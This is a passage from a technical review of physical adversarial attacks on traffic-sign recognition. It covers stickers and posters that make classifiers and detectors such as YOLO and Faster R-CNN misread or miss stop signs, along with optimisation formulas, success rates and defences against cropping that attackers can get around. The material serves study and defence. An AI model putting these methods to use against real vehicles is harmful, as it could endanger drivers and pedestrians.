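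The placement of the box is a more serious difference. Researchers score a predicted box by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A common standard counts a score of at least 0.5 as correct. Suppose the true box is a square and the predicted box is the same size but sits a third of its width too far to the left. The shared area is two thirds of the square and the total area is four thirds, so the score is exactly 0.5. The predicted box counts as correct even though it misses a third of the sign's width and contains a strip of background instead.

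By this standard YOLO scored 78.6% on mean average precision, which measures finding and labelling together, and Lu and colleagues note that such scores fall fast when the standard is stricter. The labelling step inside a detector therefore receives the pattern in many positions relative to the box, and some of these shifts may spoil it. Eykholt and colleagues had included randomly cropped views when they computed the stickers, so the stickers could tolerate some shifting. It was unknown whether they could tolerate as much as a real detector produces, and Lu and colleagues knew of no research on how detectors' boxes are distributed around objects.

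Their July tests provide some evidence for their remaining reason, context. YOLO found 30% of the unaltered signs in the full street photographs but only 11% after the team had cropped the pictures close to the sign. The background apparently helped, although cropping also made the sign fill the whole image, and YOLO may be bad at detecting objects that large. When the team photographed prints of the same crops from half a metre, with some background around them, detection rose to 65%. To the extent that context helps, it limits the attacker, who can put stickers on a sign but cannot change the street behind it.

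### Transfer and missing labels

All four reasons are plausible, but the October test can't confirm any of them, because it was also a transfer attack. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and YOLO and Faster R-CNN have different layers and different training data.

Attacks often lose much of their effect when transferred from one classifier to another, even though neither has to find the sign. In *DARTS*, the full version of *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered 1,000 images from the German benchmark to produce chosen wrong labels. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the network used to compute it, but 48% of the time on a second network trained on the same data. With a small set of sharper sign pictures, success fell from 54% on the first network to 7% on the second.

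Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues found a smaller loss in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), when they simulated infrared patterns on German signs and counted any wrong label as a success. Their patterns fooled the network they were made for in 95% to 98% of cases and other networks in 56% to 77%. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) recommends that researchers test new attacks on a broader range of models, which is useful partly because such results vary.

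MohajerAnsari and colleagues' RP2 bars often fooled newer sign classifiers, so Kühr and colleagues go too far when they mark RP2 as not transferable in their comparison of physical attacks. But those classifiers had learned to tell road signs apart. A detector trained on everyday photographs has much less in common with LISA-CNN, and the stickers might well have failed on it even if somebody had cropped the sign by hand first.

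The detectors' labels also put the stickers at a disadvantage. YOLO had been trained on COCO, and so presumably had the ready-made Faster R-CNN, since it could name stop signs. Neither had a speed-limit label, so neither could make the error the stickers were designed to cause. LISA-CNN had to distinguish a stop sign from 16 other road signs, whereas a COCO detector has to distinguish it from objects such as cars, dogs and vases. Making a stop sign look more like a speed-limit sign does not make it look more like a dog. The detectors could fail only by missing the sign or labelling it as an unrelated object, and nobody had optimised the stickers for either.

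Neither of the 2017 tests used patterns that were both computed on the detector and robust to changes of viewpoint. In July, Lu and colleagues computed patterns on the detector but did not make them robust. In October, they used robust patterns made for other networks. They said they were not claiming that detectors were immune. Later teams combined the two properties and fooled detectors. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes one such attack, which targeted the proposal stage.

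### Separating the causes

To measure how detecting the sign affects an attack, an experimenter would have to keep the classifier the same and change only the crop. The system would need a sign detector followed by a separate classifier, and the stickers would have to be computed to fool that classifier. A person would crop the sign out of every frame of a drive, the detector would crop the same frames, and the classifier would label both sets of crops. Any difference in the attack's success rate between the two sets would come from the detector.

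The experiment needs two more comparisons. Running the hand-cropped images through a second classifier would show how much less effective the attack is on a model it wasn't designed for. Filming an unaltered sign on the same road would show how often the detector misses signs even without an attack. The classifier would also need a speed-limit label, since without one it can't mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

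Sitawarin and colleagues came fairly close to this in 2018. They printed altered signs as 30-inch-wide posters, put them on a roadside pole and drove toward them from about 25 metres at 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen. Their software processed every fifth frame, or about 34 per run, and a circle-finding routine automatically supplied the crops for the classifier. For altered traffic signs, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 92.82% of the frames in which the routine found the sign. *Rogue Signs*, an earlier and shorter account, gives the figure as 95.74%.

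This is good evidence that automatic cropping alone does not ruin an attack on the classifier that follows it, and it weakens the argument that imprecise boxes make such attacks fail. However, it does not test the stop-sign attack. Sitawarin and colleagues designed the routine only for circular signs, and it detects round outlines, which a pattern inside the sign hardly affects. Both altered traffic signs in their drive-by tests were speed-limit signs made to pass for a different speed limit, and they suspect that this made the attack easier. They had also chosen prints that did well in simulation.

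The same selection may explain why their transfer result on the road looks so much better than the digital ones. In the videos, the second classifier gave the chosen label to the more successful of the two altered traffic signs in 96.68% of detected frames. An attacker can also make many patterns and use only those that fool several networks, so average transfer rates may understate what a patient attacker can do.

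Sitawarin and colleagues do not report the detection rate or a comparison with hand-cropped signs. They calculated the attack's success rate by dividing the number of misread frames by the number of frames with a detection, so frames in which the detector missed the sign did not lower the rate.

Zimmer and colleagues leave a similar gap in their 2025 road test. They designed one version of their attack for systems with two models. They projected infrared patterns onto signs and drove toward them from 30 metres away with a camera that had no infrared filter. In the stop-sign test, the classifier read a speed limit in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. But they calculated these rates over cropped frames, so the rates don't measure how often a detector would have passed the sign to the classifier.

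### The chain of probabilities

In a system with two models, a misclassification attack has to get through both. For a single frame:

P(misread) = P(found) × P(wrong label | found)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the share of wrong labels among the frames in which the detector found the sign. A hiding attack needs only the detector to fail:

P(hidden) = 1 − P(found)

In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the attack worked in about 93% of the frames where their routine found the sign. This is the second factor of the first formula. The attack would therefore have worked in 74% of all frames if the routine found the sign in 80% of them, and in 46% if it found the sign in half.

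An invented example shows how an attack's high success rate in the laboratory can fall in a complete system. Suppose a classifier misreads a stickered stop sign in 85% of hand-cropped frames. In the complete system, the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames, and the classifier misreads 60% of the detector's less tidy crops. The system therefore misreads the sign in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of frames. Of the 28-percentage-point drop, 25 points come from the less tidy crops and only three from frames where the detector missed the sign.

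The system reads the sign correctly in 38% of frames and fails to detect it in 5%. An attacker who wants the car to report a speed limit succeeds in the other 57%, while one who only wants the car not to recognize the stop sign succeeds in 62%, because failed detections also count. Now suppose the stickers also confuse the detector, so that it finds the sign in only 70% of frames. Misreadings fall to 42% of frames, but the car now fails to recognize the stop sign in 72%.

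P(found) has to be measured on the altered sign, and the October test offers some evidence about its value. Lu and colleagues presented their result as reassuring, and it was for a system in which one detector both finds and classifies the sign. In a system with two models, a detector that finds a stickered sign as easily as a real one passes it to the classifier, as a misclassification attack requires. The result suggests that P(found) could be close to its normal value, but this is only a hint because the detectors were general-purpose models, not sign detectors.

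If the system uses a confidence threshold like the one in *Rogue Signs*, P(misread) must also be multiplied by the share of wrong readings that pass the threshold, and the crops it discards add to P(hidden). A single detector uses the same scores to find and label a sign. Zimmer and colleagues count a hiding attack on such a model as successful if it pushes the highest label score for the sign's box below the detection threshold.

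Distance complicates the calculation because the detection rate and the misreading rate both change as the car approaches. In another invented case, half the frames are far from the sign and half are near. In the far frames, the detector finds the sign half the time and the classifier misreads 90% of crops. In the near frames, the detector always finds the sign and the classifier misreads 30% of crops. The system therefore misreads the sign in 45% of far frames and 30% of near frames, or 37.5% overall. Multiplying the average detection rate of 75% by the average misreading rate of 60% would incorrectly give 45%.

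The 2017 stickers probably worked best on the signs a detector was most likely to miss. They fooled the classifiers most clearly from the farther positions in the lab, and YOLO tends to miss distant signs. Multiplying the average detection rate by the average attack success rate would therefore overstate the attack, even if the detector cropped signs as neatly as a person does.

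## What cropping and rescaling do to an adversarial pattern

In a system with two models, cropping and rescaling alter the image of the stickers along with that of the sign before the classifier receives it. How much this degrades the sticker pattern depends on the distance to the sign, the accuracy of the box and the coarseness of the pattern.

### The size of a sticker in pixels

A camera records an object facing it at a width of

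size in pixels = focal length × width / distance

The focal length here is in pixels, so it accounts for both the lens and the sensor. Suppose it is 1,000 pixels, so that a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers about 88 degrees. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide then spans 76 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. The table gives the size of a 10-centimetre sticker on that sign, assuming the box fits the sign exactly and the classifier's input is 32 by 32 pixels.

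| Distance | Sign in the frame | Sticker in the frame | Sticker in the classifier's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 152 pixels | 20 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 10 m | 76 pixels | 10 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 20 m | 38 pixels | 5 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 3.3 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
| 60 m | 13 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 4.2 pixels |

The last column stays the same because the sticker always covers the same share of the sign's width. This is why Lu and colleagues object that a close crop hides the effect of distance. But a crop can't restore detail the camera never recorded. At 30 metres the camera captured the sticker with about three pixels, which the software stretches to four. The sticker returns to its usual size, but its edges are blurred and any fine pattern inside it is lost.

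With these assumptions, the sign is 32 pixels wide at about 24 metres. Closer than that, the camera records more detail than the classifier's input can hold, so the input size limits how much of the pattern's detail reaches the classifier. Farther away, the camera's resolution is the limit. If the software first halves the width of the frame, as NVIDIA's sample program does, the changeover happens at about 12 metres.

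The same calculation shows which patterns can work from a distance. The finest detail in a 32-by-32 mask is one cell, or 2.4 centimetres on the sign. If cells alternate between light and dark, the camera needs at least one pixel per cell to record them, and beyond 24 metres it has fewer. A solid 10-centimetre sticker still covers a whole pixel at 100 metres.

In the 2017 drive-by test, the sign was perhaps 20 pixels wide at the start and would have reached 32 pixels only after the car had covered more than a third of the 250 feet. The art stickers still fooled LISA-CNN in about 85% of the sampled frames. Unless the car spent most of the recording close to the sign, the stickers must have worked in many crops the software had enlarged.

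### When the box is off

A person who crops by hand can fit the box to the sign, but a detector's box is usually slightly off. If the box is 10% of its own width too far to the left, the sign and sticker move about three pixels to the right in a 32-pixel input. If the box is 20% too wide but has the right height, the software squeezes the crop horizontally into a square, and the sticker becomes 3.5 pixels wide and 4.2 high.

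Neither error is unusual. The shifted box has an intersection over union of 0.82 and the wide one 0.83, both far above the 0.5 that usually counts as correct. Such errors tend to matter more for distant signs. An error of 2.5 frame pixels is 10% of the sign's width at 30 metres but only 3% at 10 metres, where it moves the sticker by about one pixel in the classifier's input.

Training prepares a sign classifier for such shifts on ordinary signs, but only the attacker can prepare the pattern for them.

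### Fine patterns and large blocks

Rescaling software calculates most new pixels as weighted averages of neighbouring old pixels, a step known as interpolation. Suppose an attack makes the columns of an image alternately 16 brightness levels lighter and 16 levels darker, and rescaling shifts the image sideways by half a pixel. Each new pixel is then the average of a lightened pixel and a darkened one, so the changes cancel out and the pattern disappears.

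The same half-pixel shift only slightly blurs the edges of a sticker that is four columns wide and 100 levels darker than the sign. Three columns are still 100 levels darker, and one column on each side is 50 levels darker. Shrinking the image has a similar effect if the software averages all the pixels that each new pixel covers. At 10 metres, one pixel of the classifier's input covers about 2.4 by 2.4 pixels of the frame, so stripes one centimetre wide fade while the sticker remains.

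In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how much of this damage real attacks survive. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to fool the classifier Inception-v3. They then printed the altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Software used codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures out about as accurately as possible, so any loss of the attacks' effect came from printing, photographing and resampling.

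They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working after the picture is transformed. They compared the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, with two methods that take many steps of one brightness level each. The basic iterative method steps away from the correct label, and the least-likely-class method steps toward the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the destruction rates for randomly chosen pictures.

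| Largest change per pixel value | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 levels | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 levels | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 levels | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Patterns made by the crudest method survived best, and strong patterns generally survived better than faint ones. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference between methods to the iterative methods finding subtler patterns. Each figure comes from about 100 pictures, so small differences between cells mean little, but the overall trend is clear.

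They then repeated the test using only pictures on which the attack had already worked on the computer, with the network at least 80% confident in the wrong label. The fast method's attacks survived more often than before, with only 5.1% destroyed at 16 levels, but for the least-likely-class method the destruction rate rose to 87.5%. It seems that the least-likely-class patterns produced high confidence through precise relationships between pixel values that printing could not reproduce. An attacker who picks patterns by the network's confidence on a screen may therefore pick ones that fail when printed.

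To find out which part of the process did the damage, the team also applied one change at a time by computer. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. Enlarging the image of a distant sign in effect blurs it, so it is likely to damage a fine adversarial pattern on the sign.

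The camera in these tests pointed almost straight at the page in ordinary indoor light. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, notes that nobody had tested the prints under wider changes of angle or distance. The survival rates therefore overstate how often a pattern would survive such changes, at least for patterns not designed for printing.

An attacker can design for printing, however. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) compares ordinary digital attacks with versions that use the classifier's outputs on photographed prints to guide the search. The ordinary patterns failed once printed, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. The adapted patterns, with changes of between 2 and 16 levels, often reduced its accuracy to zero. They performed poorly as digital files because the search had optimised them for print. The experiment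 used only six pictures, and it isn't obvious why the fast gradient sign method failed here when it had often survived in 2016. Still, the results suggest that a physical step that ruins one pattern may do little to another designed to withstand it.

### Cropping as a defence

If a small shift can spoil an attack, a system could shift its inputs on purpose. Luo, Boix and colleagues tested this in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), two years before the stop-sign stickers. They used "foveation" to mean applying a network to a selected region of the picture instead of the whole. The term comes from the fovea, the small area of sharp vision in the eye.

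Researchers computed the smallest pattern that would fool each of three ImageNet classifiers. They counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. AlexNet, one of the three, was correct on 78.4% of unaltered pictures and 0.5% of attacked ones. When the researchers cropped the attacked pictures to the object and enlarged the crop, AlexNet's accuracy returned to 78.0%. The other two networks recovered to about 83%.

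Another of their tests resembles what happens when a detector places its box slightly off. They cropped the picture to the object and computed the attack on that crop, so the attacker knew the exact framing. AlexNet was then correct in 1.8% of cases. When they moved the crop slightly, so that it lost part of the object and took in about 12% background, accuracy rose to 76.8%, and nearly all of the attack's effect was gone.

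Luo and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation. For small changes, the score that a network gives to a label behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. A pattern with values εᵢ therefore changes the score by

Σ wᵢ · εᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of pixel i. An attack chooses each εᵢ to match the sign of its weight, so that all the terms push the same way. If the crop moves, each εᵢ meets a different weight and many of the terms cancel out. In an idealised case with 3,072 terms of equal size, the matched terms add up to 3,072 units, while terms with random signs typically add up to about 55, the square root of 3,072. Neighbouring weights in a real network are related, so the real loss is smaller. The object itself survives the move because the network has learned from objects in many positions.

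The recovery was nearly complete partly because Luo and colleagues used the smallest change that fooled the network, which left no margin for disturbance. When they instead fixed the pattern's strength at a level people could hardly see, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. To fool the network after a crop, an attacker had to make the pattern at least five times as strong. This makes it much harder to keep the pattern invisible, but matters much less for an attacker using visible black and white stickers.

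Late in 2017, two teams turned the idea into defences that used some randomness. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) took 30 random crops from each picture, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's outputs. Each crop measured 90 by 90 pixels out of 224 by 224, or about a sixth of the area. The classifier labelled 40% to 60% of the attacked pictures correctly, out of a best possible 76%, which was its accuracy on clean pictures. Without the defence, nearly all the attacks had succeeded.

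The attacker in that experiment had access to the classifier but did not know about the cropping. Cropping and rescaling are simple arithmetic, so an attacker who knows about them can easily calculate a gradient through them. Guo and colleagues recognised this weakness and wrote that a transformation protects a system in practice only if an attacker can't build it into the attack. They put more trust in two other methods, which rebuild the picture from randomly chosen pixels or from patches of clean photographs.

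Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, made much smaller changes. They enlarged each 299-by-299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and placed it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 square, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than three percentage points, and the method needed no new training. Combined with a network trained on attacked pictures, it came second among 107 entries in a public competition for defences.

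The table shows how often Inception-v3 labelled attacked pictures correctly. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are iterative methods that look for a very small change. In the third column, the software's only change was to enlarge the picture by one pixel, from 330 to 331. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and computed each pattern to work on 21 fixed combinations of size and position.

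| Attack | No defence | One-pixel enlargement | Random resizing, attacker unaware | Random resizing, attacker uses 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 10 levels | 33.0% | 51.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 97.8% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

One extra pixel almost completely defeated the two most refined attacks, and a detector's box that is 20% too wide is a much larger change. The cruder fast gradient sign method lost much less of its effect, as it had when Kurakin and colleagues printed their pictures.

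The last column shows that an attacker using only 21 of the 12,528 combinations raised the share of Carlini-Wagner patterns that got through from about 3% to 37%. Against the fast gradient sign method, the defence no longer made any difference. Xie and colleagues nevertheless presented these results as evidence that the defence held up even against a very strong attack. They argued that an attacker could not go much further, because computing a pattern against all the combinations at once would take far too long and might not work at all.

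### Averaging over many crops

An attacker doesn't need all of them. The method that makes this unnecessary, expectation over transformation, was already public when both defences appeared. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed it because earlier work, including that of Luo and colleagues, had shown how easily attacks break when the picture changes. Their attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

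maximise over x′: E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a crop, a rotation or a change of size, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label, y*, after the transformation. The second term keeps the alteration to the picture small, like the size penalty in RP2. It compares the altered and original pictures after both are transformed, using a distance d that roughly matches how different two colours look to a person.

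The attacker can't calculate these averages exactly, but can estimate them. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ J(t(x′)) ] = E[ ∇ J(t(x′)) ]

where J is the loss. At each step the computer therefore draws a few dozen random transformations, calculates the gradient for each and moves the picture in the average direction. It draws new ones for the next step. A change that helps under only one crop mostly cancels out, while a change that helps under nearly all of them builds up. The random error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, whether there are 12,528 possible transformations or infinitely many.

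Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a wrong label chosen at random. Their transformations combined rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They tested each finished picture under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, Inception-v3 gave the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of these and the right label under 0.9%. Even without an attack, the network labelled only 70% of the original pictures correctly under the same transformations.

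They also made solid objects. The best known is a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern on its shell, which the network classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and as a turtle in two. A printed baseball was less successful. The network classified it as espresso, the target label, in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that their inventors had presented at one conference as secure against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they stopped the attacker from calculating a useful gradient but left the network's errors in place. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists random transformation of the input as one of the main ways to do this. The gradient for one random crop may be useless for the next.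 Averaging the gradients over many crops restores a useful direction, and the 2018 paper concludes that attackers can get around defences of this kind.

Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally has to change the picture more to survive a wider range of transformations. A pattern that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees can be fainter than one that also has to survive shifts and changes of size. Random cropping therefore makes the attack harder, even if it doesn't prevent it. The attacker needs a more visible pattern in a digital picture, and on a stop sign will more likely need a larger sticker or succeed less often with the same one.

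### The stop-sign stickers under random crops

Most of the evidence for cropping as a defence concerns faint patterns spread over a whole picture. Stickers make strong changes in a few places, and a defence that works against one may not work against the other. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) showed this for two other defences. One trains the classifier on pictures with faint attack patterns. The other classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and takes the most frequent label.

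Wu and colleagues digitally pasted RP2-style stickers onto 40 stop signs from the LISA dataset. Against the stronger attacks, the best network trained on faint patterns classified fewer than half of the signs correctly, and the noise method classified slightly more than 60% correctly. The trained networks had done much better against the faint patterns used in their training. Wu and colleagues did not print the stickers or vary the viewpoint, which they point out makes their simulated stickers somewhat stronger than real ones. They then trained classifiers on images partly covered by an adversarial rectangle and report that these held up well against the stickers.

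Eykholt and colleagues tested the effect of cropping directly by repeating their art-sticker experiment with pseudo-random crops that kept at least most of the sign in the picture. The table compares the average rates with those from the hand-cropped lab pictures.

| Classifier | Hand crop, chosen label | Random crop, chosen label | Hand crop, any wrong label | Random crop, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
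| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 87% | 100% |

When the sign was framed more loosely, the attack's success rate at producing a chosen speed limit fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. Looser framing had much less effect on whether the classifier recognised the stop sign. LISA-CNN identified it correctly in only 10% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN never did. GTSRB-CNN gave the chosen speed limit in 60% of cases and another wrong label in the other 40%.

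These results fall far short of the near-total recovery that Luo and colleagues and Xie and colleagues saw after a small shift. The difference makes sense because the stickers are large and solid, so interpolation barely affects them. The random crops used in computing the stickers also made them better able to withstand this test, though they still lost some precision.

Eykholt and colleagues give no result for unaltered signs under the same random crops. The classifier may misread a sign with its edge cropped off even if it has no stickers, so the cropping may account for part of the 90% and 100% rates. They also don't say how many crops they made or how far off-centre these were. The hand-cropped rates come from only 15 lab positions, so the rise from 87% to 100% on GTSRB-CNN is a difference of two pictures.

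Random crops also differ from a detector's crops, whose errors have causes. A detector may cut off the same side of a sign in frame after frame because a pole or a second sign stands there, and a large sticker might shift the detector's box to one side. The 70% and 60% are best read as rough estimates of how often an attacker who has a copy of the classifier gets it to give the chosen label once a detector has found the sign.

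An attacker with a copy of the detector could improve on random boxes by running the detector on ordinary stop signs, recording where its boxes fall, and using those boxes to compute the stickers. Against a commercial system, the attacker would have to guess how much the boxes vary. If the guessed range is too narrow, the stickers can fail when a box falls outside it. Guessing too wide a range makes them less effective at every position.

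### When shrinking creates the attack

Rescaling can also create an attack if the attacker can edit the digital file. Some fast methods of shrinking a picture ignore most of its pixels. Suppose software reduces a picture from 320 by 320 pixels to 32 by 32 by the simplest method, which keeps one pixel from each 10 by 10 block. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can change only those. The full-size picture still looks like a stop sign with faint specks, because 99% of its pixels are unchanged, but the shrunken version is whatever picture the attacker chose, such as a clean speed-limit sign.

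This is called an image-scaling attack. The attacker needs to know the two picture sizes and the shrinking method, but nothing about the classifier, which correctly classifies the picture it receives. A simple remedy is for the software to average all 100 pixels in a block, so that changing one of them from black to white moves the average by only about 2.5 of the 255 levels.

The trick is much harder on a road because the attacker would have to place each speck exactly where the software takes its sample. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the start of this section, one frame pixel covers about a centimetre of a sign 10 metres away. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 16 km/h moves about 15 centimetres between frames, enough to make the sign about one pixel wider in each frame. The detector's box also moves a little, and the sampling points move with it, so specks that lined up in one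 frame would miss in the next.

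## Attacks designed to fool the detector itself

YOLO and Faster R-CNN still found the stickered stop signs in the October test, but nobody had optimised the 2017 stickers to fool those detectors. Within a year, three groups, including the sceptics who had run that test, optimised patterns specifically to fool detectors and made stop signs that the detectors often missed or mislabelled.

### Every box that could report the sign

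An attacker fools a classifier by changing the one label it gives to a cropped image. A detector makes many predictions per frame, and an attack meant to hide a sign fails if any of them still reports it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked YOLO v2, which divides the frame into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. For every box, it outputs a position and size, the probability that the box contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 labels. The software discards a box if its object probability multiplied by its highest label probability is below a threshold, here 0.1.

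Most of these boxes are far from the sign, but several usually overlap it. Suppose three overlapping boxes have stop-sign scores of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. Normally the software keeps the first and deletes the other two as duplicates. If a sticker lowers only the first score, to 0.05, the software drops that box and reports the second. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push all three scores below 0.1.

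Eykholt and colleagues kept the framework of RP2, the method behind the 2017 stickers, but replaced the term for the label:

minimise over δ: λ · TV(M·δ) + NPS + E[ max P(s, b) ]

As before, δ is the change to the sign, M is the mask and NPS is the non-printability score. P(s, b) is the probability that box b in cell s contains a stop sign, and "max" takes the highest probability in the frame. The search lowers that probability until another box has the highest one, then lowers that box's probability. E averages the maximum over many views of the sign.

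The team's first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place. Because a sign that moves across the frame falls into different cells of YOLO's grid, the researchers placed and rotated it at random in every round of the search. The old size penalty had also produced speckled patterns that lost their effect with distance, so they replaced it with total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

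Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attacked Faster R-CNN and found that lowering the average stop-sign score of the boxes worked slightly better than lowering the highest. Using the average lets the search work on every box at once, but the average can be low even when the attack fails. For example, scores of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.62 average only 0.22, yet the third box may be enough for a detection.

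Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, also used an average, but wanted Faster R-CNN to report a particular wrong object:

minimise over x′: E[ (1/m) · Σ L(rᵢ, y′) ] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

Here x is the normal sign, x′ the altered one and y′ the chosen label. The detector proposes m regions, and L is the loss for label y′ in region rᵢ. The constant c sets how closely the altered sign must resemble the original. Faster R-CNN discards many of its proposed regions, and gradients can't pass through that step. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the proposal stage first in each round, treated the surviving regions as fixed and calculated the gradient only for their labels.

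### Why the patterns are so conspicuous

Lu and colleagues could fool Faster R-CNN on a single photograph with tiny changes. They then looked for one pattern that would keep working as a camera approached the sign. They recorded 22 videos of a camera moving toward stop signs and took five frames from each. They used twelve videos to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop the search and five to test the result. Every pattern that worked on new videos changed the sign drastically, even when they penalised any departure from a normal stop sign during the search.

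The same printed pattern has to lower the scores of large and small boxes in many parts of the frame, and a faint change that lowers one box's score may not affect the next. The camera also loses fine detail at a distance. The detector can still use the sign's octagonal outline and the street behind it, which a sticker doesn't change, so the pattern has to outweigh those cues.

Lu and colleagues digitally pasted three of their patterns into video frames, and Faster R-CNN found the stop sign in at most 9% of frames. They then printed the patterns at full size, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN found this sign and an unaltered one nearby.

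| Pattern | Altered sign found | Unaltered sign found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 frames (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 frames (43%) | 77 of 159 frames (48%) |
| Third | 78 of 209 frames (37%) | 151 of 205 frames (74%) |

Only the third pattern, by far the most extreme, clearly made a difference. The comparison with the unaltered sign is uneven, because the unaltered sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one was 30. Faster R-CNN missed the smaller sign against a bright sky in almost every distant frame of the first two tests, so the attack could do little to reduce detection further in those frames.

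The background also made a large difference for the third pattern. In front of trees, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the unaltered one in 71. Against the sky at close range, it found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames. Lu and colleagues suspect that the dark pattern blended into the trees, and Chen and colleagues object that even a person would have trouble seeing it there. A sign that blends into trees is still a hazard, but the detector's failure to find it there is weak evidence that the computed pattern fooled the detector.

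Lu and colleagues concluded that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence. They also tried confining the pattern to a small region of the sign, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally, on distant signs. The poor results may be due as much to their method as to the detector, since Eykholt and colleagues soon succeeded with stickers on a different detector.

Large patterns can still fool a detector after a picture loses fine detail. Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of attacked pictures and enlarged them again. Faster R-CNN then found all ten signs that carried a pattern made for a single photograph, but the third printed sign remained as hard to find as before.

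### Posters and stickers on YOLO v2

Eykholt and colleagues tested a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers placed across the top and bottom of the sign. They filmed each from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture. They computed both patterns using YOLO v2, then ran Faster R-CNN on the same kind of footage to test whether the attacks transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

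| Detector | Pattern | Lab | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

On YOLO v2, the attack worked in most frames even outdoors. The stickers did worst near the end of each video, when one of them had left the picture but the rest of the sign was still visible. A poster doesn't have this weakness, because any visible part of the sign shows some of the pattern.

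The outdoor results on Faster R-CNN are much lower. If a car had taken a majority vote over the frames, it would have missed the sign with YOLO v2 but found it with Faster R-CNN. The thresholds also differ. The Faster R-CNN program reported an object only if its score was at least 80%, so a sign that scored 70% counted as hidden. A lower threshold might have reduced the transfer rates further.

Each percentage comes from 209 to 249 frames, which is several seconds of video in which neighbouring frames look much alike. Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often the two detectors missed an unaltered sign in the same places. The 30-foot starting distance is a bigger limitation for driving. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in about two thirds of a second, so the videos show only the end of an approach, when it is too late to stop. The researchers note that they tested a detector in isolation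 and left testing a complete control system to later work.

They also tried an appearing attack, placing several copies of a printed patch on a cupboard and an office wall. In footage from within 10 feet, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They had spent less effort on this attack and call the results preliminary.

### A stop sign that becomes a person

Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters. They designed one sign to make Faster R-CNN report a person, another to make it report a sports ball, and a third to cause an error of any kind. They made a strong version and a fainter version of each.

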